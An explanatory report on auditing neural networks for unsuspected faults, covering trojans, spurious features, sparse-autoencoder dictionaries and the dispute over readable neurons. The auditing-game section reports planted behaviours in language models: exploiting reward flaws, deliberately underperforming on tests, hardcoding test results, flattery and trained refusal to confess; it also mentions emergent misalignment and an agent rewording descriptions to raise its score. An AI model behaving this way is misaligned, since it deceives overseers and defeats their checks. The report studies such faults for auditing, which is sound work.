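In these results, stronger dependences were not easier to find. People most often identified the object triggers, which were by far the weakest, changing the network's answer only 31–43% of the time. The style triggers worked 82–100% of the time, yet people mostly did no better than guessing when asked to identify them. Success seems to have depended on whether a program could draw the trigger as a recognizable thing. The comparison is imperfect because people chose objects from a list of words and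 the other triggers from pictures.

Even where the methods succeeded, the task was easier than finding an unsuspected fault. The participants only had to recognize the right answer in a list of eight, which is much easier than coming up with it. The programs were also given the class each trojan produced and, for half of the patches and styles, the class of picture it worked on, neither of which an auditor of an ordinary network would know.

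### Correcting a fault that nobody has labelled

Methods for repairing networks often assume that someone has already found the fault. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five correction methods on image classifiers with little data and a strong spurious feature. Four of the five need group labels, which record each image's class and whether it has the spurious feature. Only someone who already knows the feature can write those labels by hand.

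A tool called SpRAy is meant to supply the labels automatically. It makes an attribution map for each image and groups similar maps together, on the theory that each group reflects a different way of reaching the answer. A person then looks at the groups. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, half of the zeros were red and every other digit was white. The maps for the zeros split neatly into two groups, one in which the network relied on colour and one in which it relied on shape. SpRAy can search for unsuspected faults because nobody has to name the colour in advance. But Delzer and Bender found that it struggled when the features were complex or when very few images broke the spurious pattern. The shortage of such images also makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked, because a validation set may contain only a handful of them.

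The most consistently effective method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, the only one of the five that doesn't need group labels. For each image, a generator makes a small but visible change that flips the network's answer, and a teacher judges whether the right answer has changed too. In one example, a network was supposed to recognize smiling faces but had learned to use the boldness of a watermark. The generator made the watermark bolder and left the mouth alone, so the teacher would label the new picture "not smiling" and add it to the training data. The teacher only has to know what a smile is, because the generator finds the watermark by looking for changes that flip the network's answer. But the method relies on changes that people can see and understand, so it can't be expected to expose features they can't perceive.

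Language models offer another partial exception. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower task, can have side effects that nobody expects. One famous case is emergent misalignment, in which models that learned to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, prove that one can sometimes recover such a hidden factor from the change in the model's weights, without a label for it. Their argument is that a malicious tone shared by every training example pushes the weights the same way each time, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. The strongest single direction of change should then belong to the hidden factor. If *match* measures how closely the recovered directions agree with the true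 ones, with 1 for perfect agreement, then

*match ≥ 1 − 2m / (s·√r) − (a term that shrinks as examples are added)*

where *m* is the size of the average push from the task, *s* the average push from the hidden factor, and *r* the number of directions over which the task spreads. If *s* is ten times *m* and *r* is 25, the match is at least 0.96 with enough data. If *s* is a third of *m*, the right-hand side is below zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

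Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prevented further training from building on that direction. This removed all of the misalignment caused by insecure code in a model with 32 billion parameters, which kept 98% of its gain on the task. In a smaller model, it cut the misalignment caused by bad medical advice to about a fifth. The faults in these tests were already known, but the method did not use that knowledge. It finds a fault that is strong, consistent across examples and introduced by fine-tuning. A weaker fault, or one from the original training, would not stand out in the same way.

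### Auditing games with language models

Research on unsuspected faults has largely moved to language models, where the planted fault is usually a behaviour. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and other groups try to find it without being told what it is. In the best-known game, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was rewarded. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes that result and another game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests. Such games need skilled people, who cannot play the same game again once they know the answer.

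Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 behaviours. Some, like constant flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others, like giving only positive feedback to users who are Anthropic researchers, depend on a feature of the input. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The table gives some of the overall results.

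| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Reads or changes activations? | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the agent has begun, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Reports from an automated tester, Petri | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

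The helper model writes many varied inputs for the agent. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, despite some individual successes. In one group of 16, they raised the number of runs that found a bias against AI regulation from 1 to 8, though two of the three techniques reached 15 with the helper.

The behaviour towards Anthropic researchers also shows the limit of a fixed dataset. None of the tools that use activations helped to find it. Several of them read activations from 50 generic prompts, which probably didn't include a message from an Anthropic researcher. When the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, with a helper's assistance, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This supplied the missing input, so the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one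 version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

An agent can also fail to suspect the right fault even when a tool gives it the right evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis against evidence but hard to choose one from a vast range of possibilities. A stronger agent might well do better.

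Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, made that choice much easier by giving an AI agent a short list of candidate facts. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts, using a hidden rule that involved one to four of them. The agent saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted others, with or without the output of one interpretability tool. When the models gave no explanation of their decisions, the agent was right 75.0% of the time without a tool, 79.7% with the best tool (a refined attribution method), and 74.9% with a tool based on sparse autoencoders.

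Zhong and colleagues also tested whether each tool's output could separate the facts that a rule used from those it ignored. The attribution methods did this fairly well (AUC above 0.79), but the sparse autoencoders performed at chance. Their explanation is that most tools reveal which facts the model represents, while attribution methods reveal which ones affect its decision. When they trained models to explain their rules truthfully, reading the explanation did better than any tool, at 81.8%. In other experiments, therefore, a tool may appear to read a model's internals when asking the model directly would have worked as well.

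### From planted faults to natural ones

Software engineers can estimate how many bugs remain in a program by planting some extra bugs and seeing what share of them a search finds. If the search finds six of ten planted bugs along with 30 natural ones, the program probably had about 50 natural bugs, of which 20 remain. The estimate assumes that planted and natural bugs are equally easy to find.

The AuditBench results show how much the estimated total depends on that assumption. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in different ways. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and had more effective training against confessing. Finding thirty natural faults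 would imply a total of about 58 at the first rate and about 135 at the second. Nobody knows which type natural faults resemble more, or whether they resemble either.

Planted faults are probably too easy to find. A network usually has only one, and the experimenters make sure that it is strong and can describe it in words. Casper and colleagues warn that finding trojans may be much easier than real debugging for this reason. The fine-tuning used to plant a fault can also leave traces in the network's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of 33 models with planted behaviours to those of the original models. An AI agent could often work out the purpose of the fine-tuning, even from activations on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues describe these traces as "artificially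 strong" compared with what more varied, realistic training would leave.

But planting can also make faults artificially hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of the models from Pando and found that training had damaged them. Their general conversation scored 86% as well as the original model's, and their reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Wang and colleagues then retrained the models with a gentler method. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so the damage may have caused part of its failure in Pando. Szablewski and colleagues, in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), planted harmless quirks by several methods and tried to make the models display them equally strongly. How easily tools could read a quirk still depended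 heavily on the training method.

Some planted faults are also deliberately concealed, as in the models trained not to confess, whereas natural shortcuts are not. An agent gets no credit for reporting a real fault that was already in the underlying model. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove such faults from Llama before planting their own, so their success rates may understate how often the agent found something wrong.

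Because of these biases, the success rate on planted faults cannot be used to estimate the rate for natural ones. The failures are still informative, because the researchers knew that a fault existed and could describe it exactly. An auditor who misses half of such faults has weak grounds for declaring a network free of faults. Higher success rates would not fully justify that conclusion either, because every such experiment tests for a fault that its designers could think of.

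## How many features networks have, and how many have been found

Experiments with planted faults cannot show how many features an ordinary network has. The first premise of the scale argument is that such a network has very many features and that people have found only a small part of them. Nobody has a complete count for any large network, so the evidence consists of partial lists and estimates of what they omit.

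### Inventories of image classifiers

The most systematic lists of features describe classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Salient ImageNet*, used the neurons in a network's second-to-last layer as feature detectors. The network's score for each class is a weighted sum of these neurons' activations, so each neuron contributes its activation times its weight. For each class, Singla and Feizi picked the five neurons that contributed most on average. Paid online workers then looked at the photographs that activated each neuron most strongly, with heat maps showing where the response came from, and judged whether the neuron was responding to the object or to something else (a "spurious" feature). One spurious feature was fingers, which helped the network recognize the class "band aid".

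The original study covered 232 classes, and *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers all 1,000. Annotators judged 630 of 5,000 class-feature pairs to be spurious, or about one in eight. The labour was modest for a dataset of this size, because each judgement needed only a few pictures and the heat maps could then mark the same feature on many more photographs automatically.

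Moayeri and colleagues also ranked the photographs in each class by how strongly the spurious features appeared, and compared the accuracy of 89 other models on the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking. Classes with a large gap in accuracy for one model tended to have a large gap for the others. The training data therefore seem to matter more than the network's design, and an inventory of features made with one network is partly useful for another.

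The inventory covers only the quarter of one percent of class and neuron pairs that the workers looked at. The network was a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 neurons in that layer, so there are about two million pairs. Each omitted neuron contributes less, but the network adds up all their contributions. The share of spurious pairs among the rest may not be one in eight, because the workers saw only the strongest contributors.

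The judgement also depended mainly on where the heat map fell, so an odd texture on the object's own surface would count as part of the object. Singla and Feizi chose a network trained to resist tiny changes in the picture, because the neurons of such networks are easier to interpret. Their inventory may therefore miss features that only ordinary networks use.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) applied a stricter test in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They looked for combinations of neurons that contributed to a class, and flagged a combination when its highest-scoring photographs seemed to share something other than the object. They then collected photographs that contained the suspected feature but not the object. If the network still predicted the class, the feature alone was enough to produce that answer. For example, a bird feeder with no bird could produce "hummingbird", and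 graffiti could produce "freight car". Their dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 such photographs for each of 100 classes.

This test gives strong evidence that each listed fault is real, but it excludes any feature that changes the answer only in combination with others. In the two-cue classifier described earlier, cue *B* changes the answer only when *A* is missing or close to zero. A classifier could depend on many such features without any of them passing the test.

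These inventories show that an ordinary image classifier can have hundreds of spurious features that people recognize once they see them. This count is a lower limit, because both inventories began with the strongest contributions and the true total is unknown.

### Dictionaries for language models

A language model has no fixed set of classes to list its features by, so researchers have mostly relied on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which leaves roughly 12 million in use. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an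 SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens of text. Changes to the training method kept inactive latents to 7%.

The researchers chose these numbers of latents before training, and another SAE would have produced a somewhat different list, so the numbers are not counts of the features in either model. Gaps in the dictionaries are better evidence that many features remain to be found.

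Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London boroughs in their largest SAE, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name every borough when asked. Across other families of concepts, such as chemical elements and animals, they found that concepts that appear more often in the training data are more likely to have their own latents, and that larger dictionaries include rarer concepts. If this pattern continues, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active latents. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full list, even for that one layer. When OpenAI announced the GPT-4 work, it gave the same estimate of billions or trillions of features mentioned earlier.

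Those large numbers are extrapolations that assume each concept needs its own latent. A model could instead represent a borough by combining features such as "London", "local government" and "north of the river", much as an SAE can describe a blue square with one latent for the colour and one for the shape. If so, the lack of a latent for a borough would not mean that the dictionary had missed a feature, and the true list of basic features could be much shorter. Still, the missing boroughs show that nobody can conclude that a model lacks a concept just because the dictionary has no latent for it.

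Later work has extended dictionaries to more of the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary that covers every layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It has 30 million features, slightly fewer than the largest dictionary for Sonnet. It was also trained to reproduce what the layers compute, which partly answers the objection that SAEs describe only the activations. The researchers used it to trace how features in one layer contributed to features in later ones.

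### Why measures of coverage disagree

Researchers often report the share of the variation in a layer's activations that a dictionary reproduces. If *h* is the vector of activations, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average of *h* over many tokens, then

*variation reproduced = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)*

They can also put the reconstruction back into the network and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. Writing *L* for the loss on that task,

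*loss recovered = (L_removed − L_replaced) / (L_removed − L_original)*

Here *L_removed* is the loss with the layer's activations set to zero, and *L_replaced* is the loss with the reconstruction in their place. The table gives published results for the dictionaries above.

| Measure | Dictionary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | Claude 3 Sonnet, 34 million | At least 65% |
| London boroughs with their own latent | Claude 3 Sonnet, 34 million | About 60% |
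| Loss recovered | GPT-4, 16 million | About 98% |
| Training compute of an equally good model | GPT-4, 16 million | About 10% of GPT-4's |
| Prompts with a satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million | About 25% |

The two results for GPT-4 come from the same SAE and the same loss. Setting a layer to zero raises the loss so much that almost any reasonable reconstruction recovers most of the increase. The last few percent are much harder to recover, and developers spend most of their computing power on improvements of that size. With this SAE's reconstruction in place of the original layer, GPT-4 would predict text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. The 98% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much of GPT-4's ability the SAE captures.

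The prompt-based measure is stricter in another way, because it requires someone to understand how the features produced an answer. Lindsey and colleagues add that even their successful explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model does on those prompts.

A more serious problem for debugging is that averages over tokens hide rare features. A feature that is active once in a billion tokens barely changes the result of either formula, so a dictionary could score 99.99% on both and still omit it. If that feature makes a model write insecure code whenever a certain company's name appears, it could harm the company even though it is rarely active in ordinary text.

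Whether the unexplained part can be used to estimate how many features are still missing depends on what it consists of. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) studied this in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They subtracted each reconstruction from the original activations, then measured how much of the error they could predict from those activations with a linear formula.

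They could predict about half of it. The other half stayed roughly the same size as the SAEs grew, as long as the number of active latents didn't change. It also seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features, and SAEs trained on it performed worse, but it still accounted for a proportionate share of the damage to the model's predictions. The SAEs may introduce some of this error themselves, or some of the network's activity may not be a sum of a few directions. In either case, adding latents may never remove it, so the unexplained 35% for Claude 3 Sonnet can't be converted into a number of missing features.

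Some techniques aim at only part of a model's activity. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a method that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words. They found that the model can report and reason with these concepts, but that beneath them is "a much larger volume of automatic processing". A complete list of the reportable concepts would leave out that processing, which could well include a shortcut such as responding to a watermark.

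### Estimating what a sample has missed

Statistics offers two ways to reason about features that nobody has seen. The numbers in both of the following illustrations are invented.

Suppose that a feature occurs on average once per billion tokens, and that researchers examine a sample of a billion tokens. If occurrences are independent, the chance that the sample contains none is

*(1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37*

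So there is about a 37% chance that the feature is absent. Three billion tokens would reduce this to about 5%. In real text, occurrences cluster, because a page that mentions an obscure subject once usually mentions it again, so the chance of missing the feature altogether is higher than the formula gives. If a service processes a trillion tokens a day, the feature would occur in them about a thousand times.

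An SAE may also fail to learn the feature even when it appears in the sample. The 40 billion tokens used for the GPT-4 dictionary would contain it about 40 times, but an SAE gains very little from using a latent for something that rare when the same latent could represent something common. If an SAE did learn the feature, a check on 10 million tokens, like the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, would have about a 1% chance of including a token that activates the latent, so researchers would almost certainly count the latent as inactive.

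For the other illustration, suppose that engineers trace 10,000 of a model's errors, each to one responsible feature. Some features account for hundreds of errors, but 300 of them turn up only once. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking, is

*share of future errors from unseen features ≈ (features seen once) / (errors examined) = 300 / 10,000 = 3%*

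To check the reasoning, we can remove one error at random from the 10,000 and treat it as the next to arrive. Its feature is missing from the remaining 9,999 exactly when that feature had appeared only once, which is true for 300 of the 10,000 errors.

The estimate doesn't give the number of unseen features, since the same 3% could come from several hundred features or from several million much rarer ones. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a minimum. If 300 features appeared exactly once and 100 exactly twice, there should be at least 300² / (2 × 100) = 450 that have not appeared.

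This is a better measure of progress than dictionary size because it concerns errors that users would meet. However, its conditions are demanding. Future inputs must come from the same source as the sample, and the engineers must identify each cause correctly. An attacker who searches for a rare trigger deliberately breaks the first condition. The measure also covers only errors, so it would miss a classifier that relies on the scanner but still gives the right answer.

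### The dispute over readable neurons

Researchers built the dictionaries because they believed that individual neurons were mostly unreadable. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed that belief in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. If he is right, a network has a finite list of readable parts, and the feature counts above are large partly because researchers chose a poor unit to count.

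The most famous unreadable neuron was in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which unrelated features share a neuron. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the dispute, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape common to cat faces and cars. If so, the neuron detects a single feature, and people misread it because they described the pictures in terms of objects.

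Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit, a set of connected neurons, that he and Chris Olah found in 2019. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, and they thought this stored the car feature for later layers to recover. He now says no later neuron recovers it, and he knows of no other published example.

He attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's last layers mainly to the network's design. He retrained it on the same data and at the same size, but with later architectural improvements, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. Smaller versions were still easy to interpret but had coarser neurons, such as one that responded to many kinds of car.

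His main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each side a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots; about 7% have two related jobs; and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures come from a neuron's growth during training. One neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

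He contrasts this with an OpenAI project he started, which in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The jump from 1.7% to 90% partly reflects a difference in tests. The OpenAI project had GPT-4 describe neurons in the much older GPT-2 XL, then scored each description by how well another run of GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it. Deciding whether a pole has "one main job" is an easier test. Cammarata says that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one thing, and that he gave a number partly because early readers wanted one.

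Goodfire published more controlled tests in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token to a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on each token, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. Given only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

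That last result is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real about a neuron. The 95% figure is weaker evidence that they are complete, because random text is easy to rule out. One neuron that Tigges and colleagues studied responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado could still do very well on such a test. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions, and they find that their descriptions work best for strong firings. A rare dependence may lie in the weak firings, and removing those hardly changes an average.

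Other groups have found support for parts of the argument. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) credits the research lab Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful to the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output instead of what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fired for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but it added "John" to the output in both cases.

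For debugging, an auditor needs to know what triggers a neuron as well as what it does, and a neuron with a single effect can have many triggers. An auditor who labelled this neuron "John" would have described its effect correctly without learning that password-cracking tools activate it.

The strongest quantitative challenge comes from inneratom-ai, who repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models. For each one, they measured how many neurons it must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family, but a larger number:

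| Model family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

So even if every neuron had an accurate one-line description, explaining nearly all of the largest Gemma model's performance on one token could take 286,000 descriptions. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also found that the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. They had not yet checked whether this applies to the model Goodfire used, and they expected it might not.

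There is also some evidence that networks have fewer basic parts than the dictionaries suggest. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, points out that VPD, a Goodfire method for analysing a network's parameters, finds fewer active components in the neuron layers than there are neurons. Linsefors argues that packing extra features into those layers would cause too much interference, but does expect packing in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 describe the residual stream, so they could need many more items than a layer has neurons, even if Cammarata is right about the neurons.

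The best-known critics mostly dispute how much the essay changes. As *Media Monitor* recounts, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay makes the field look further along than it is. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Nanda's team had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

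Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because someone could know what nearly every neuron mainly does and still understand very little of how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. That is the important question here, because a network can depend on a property of the input that no single neuron represents.

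The essay weakens the premise that most features are unfound, at least for the basic parts. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore about 3.3 million poles, and AI agents could plausibly describe them all. Cammarata estimates that 2–4% of the poles, or roughly 65,000 to 130,000, would remain unexplained. He also found that smaller networks have coarser neurons, which suggests that even an accurate label such as "car" would omit which kinds of car, or which backgrounds, the neuron responds to most.

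## What a complete search would cost

The scale argument has two premises, that there are a large number of features and that nobody can carry out a complete search for them. The word "can" in the second premise might mean three different things.

A finite search could in principle answer any precisely stated question about an ordinary network, because the network has a finite number of parameters and takes inputs of limited size. The hip-fracture classifier took images 299 pixels on a side. If each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, there are 256^268,203 possible images, a number with about 646,000 digits. A computer could in principle run the classifier on all of them and record every output.

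A complete search could be intractable in the worst case, meaning that on at least some networks, every method needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the network's size. Or it could just be too expensive today. Cheaper computers might solve the second problem, but they would not invalidate a proof of intractability.

### Single features and combinations

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents. If a person could understand each one in a minute, going through them all would take

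*34,000,000 minutes ÷ 60 ÷ 2,000 hours a year ≈ 280 working years*

That is a lot of work but not an impossible amount. A staff of 280 could finish in a year, and at $50 an hour their wages would come to about $28 million. Pairs of latents are another matter. There are

*34,000,000 × 33,999,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁴*

of them, and a minute for each would take 4.8 billion working years.

Pairs matter because features can act jointly. Let *g* be 1 if a network gives a certain answer and 0 if it doesn't. The joint effect of features *A* and *B* is

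*g(both present) − g(only A) − g(only B) + g(neither)*

The joint effect of two features is the model's output with both present, minus its output with each one alone, plus its output with neither. If the joint effect is zero, the two separate effects add up, and testing each feature alone is enough. Suppose a bank's model rejects applicants only if they live in a certain postcode and use a certain phone. The joint effect on rejection is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and adding either feature alone to an ordinary application changes nothing. In the two-cue classifier described earlier, either cue is enough for the right answer, so the joint effect is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and deleting one cue at a time does not reveal that the classifier depends on either.

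Testing a network's components one at a time can also be misleading. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example in which three components output *x₂*, *x₁* and *x₁*, and the network combines them by exclusive-or. The two copies of *x₁* cancel, so the network outputs *x₂*. Both copies look necessary because removing either one alone changes the network's output, but removing both leaves it unchanged.

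A set of 300 features forms 2³⁰⁰ groups of all sizes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to ever test one by one.

A search doesn't have to test every pair of features, because most pairs never occur together. In the SAEs studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), fewer than 60 latents are active on any token, which makes fewer than 1,770 pairs per token. If a dictionary of 34 million latents were equally sparse, ten million tokens could contain at most 18 billion different pairs, about one in 33,000 of all possible pairs. But testing only the pairs that occur in a sample misses rare ones. Two independent features that each occur once in a million tokens will coincide only once in a trillion. It also misses pairs of features that occur on different tokens, which a language model can combine.

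### How a language model describes a feature

Automated interpretation replaces the human reader with a language model. Paulo and colleagues built a pipeline that works in three steps:

1. They run ten million tokens of text through the network and its SAE, and record where each latent is active.
2. For each latent, they show a language model 40 snippets of text, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and the strength of each activation listed. The model writes a short description of the pattern.
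3. They give the description to a language model along with other snippets, and ask which ones activate the latent. They call this test detection. In a variant called fuzzing, the model judges whether someone has marked the right tokens.

In the paper's example, the description covers verbs and prepositions of movement, often movement back to a place. A model given this description should accept "were forced to retreat" and reject a snippet about frozen pizzas.

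The approach goes back to an OpenAI project that Cammarata started, described in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The project covered all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Its test was harder than detection because GPT-4 had to predict the strength of each activation. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8 and that the "vast majority" scored poorly.

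In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, down from about $200,000 with earlier methods. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a project for the SPAR research programme's autumn 2025 cohort, built a more expensive agent that runs its own experiments on each latent before describing it. It costs $0.39 to $1.70 per latent. The table applies these prices, and those of Paulo and colleagues, to 34 million latents.

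| Work | Per million latents | For 34 million |
|---|---|---|
| One minute of a person's time, at $50 an hour | $830,000 | $28 million |
| Description by Llama 3.1 70B | $200 | $6,800 |
| Detection and fuzzing scores from Llama | $12,600 | $430,000 |
| The same scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $117,000 | $4 million |
| Investigation by an agent | $390,000–1.7 million | $13–58 million |

A large AI company could afford any of these, so cost is no longer a good reason to doubt that every item on a list of this size can be described. Checking a description costs about 60 times as much as writing it, even with the cheaper model. For pairs, the company could still afford only the crudest treatment. One cheap description of each pair would cost about $116 billion, and having an agent investigate each pair would cost at least $225 trillion.

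The pipeline also has no examples to work from when a latent never activates on the text used. Of the 131,000 latents in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, 15% never activated on the ten million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%.

### How often the descriptions are wrong

Feature absorption is one way a latent can miss some of the inputs it seems to detect. To measure such misses, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model 15 snippets that activated a latent and had the model write ten similar ones. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of new snippets that activated it.

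In a sample of latents from an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. To check whether bad snippets caused the low sensitivity, human judges compared the original examples with new snippets that had failed to activate the latent. They rated 79% of these snippets indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% of the new snippets that did activate it.

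About 6% of the apparently clear latents miss at least half of what they seem to detect. Parkhamchuk and Payne wrongly cite the study as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. The drop in sensitivity as SAEs grow is more worrying than the 6% rate. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, so a longer list of features has less reliable entries. Tian and colleagues also had to exclude 79% of latents in the million-latent SAEs, many because they were too rare, and the rate among the excluded latents is unknown.

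Parkhamchuk and Payne started by reading descriptions themselves. They took the first 50 latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and judged the descriptions that Delphi, the software library for the Paulo pipeline, had produced in one pass. They failed 19 of the 50:

| Failure | Descriptions |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described the input when the latent is really about the output | 7 |
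| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

The 38% failure rate therefore includes some descriptions that are merely hard to read. The seven output cases are more serious for debugging. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that makes a model produce words about reputation, although no simple input pattern activates it. A description based only on the input would leave out what the latent does.

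Their agent was supposed to correct such failures. On 27 latents it averaged 81.6% on the automatic tests, slightly below Delphi's 83.8%. Human experts, who could also run experiments, averaged 67.6%, but this doesn't show that they understood the latents less well. For one latent, Delphi's description was "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection. A human expert added that the latent also responds to "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59% because the scoring model made more errors with the longer description. The agent also adapted to the test. In one run it reworded a description 45 times, without further investigation, for a gain of about 2%. Parkhamchuk and Payne used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might describe latents and score descriptions more accurately, though a higher score alone would not show this.

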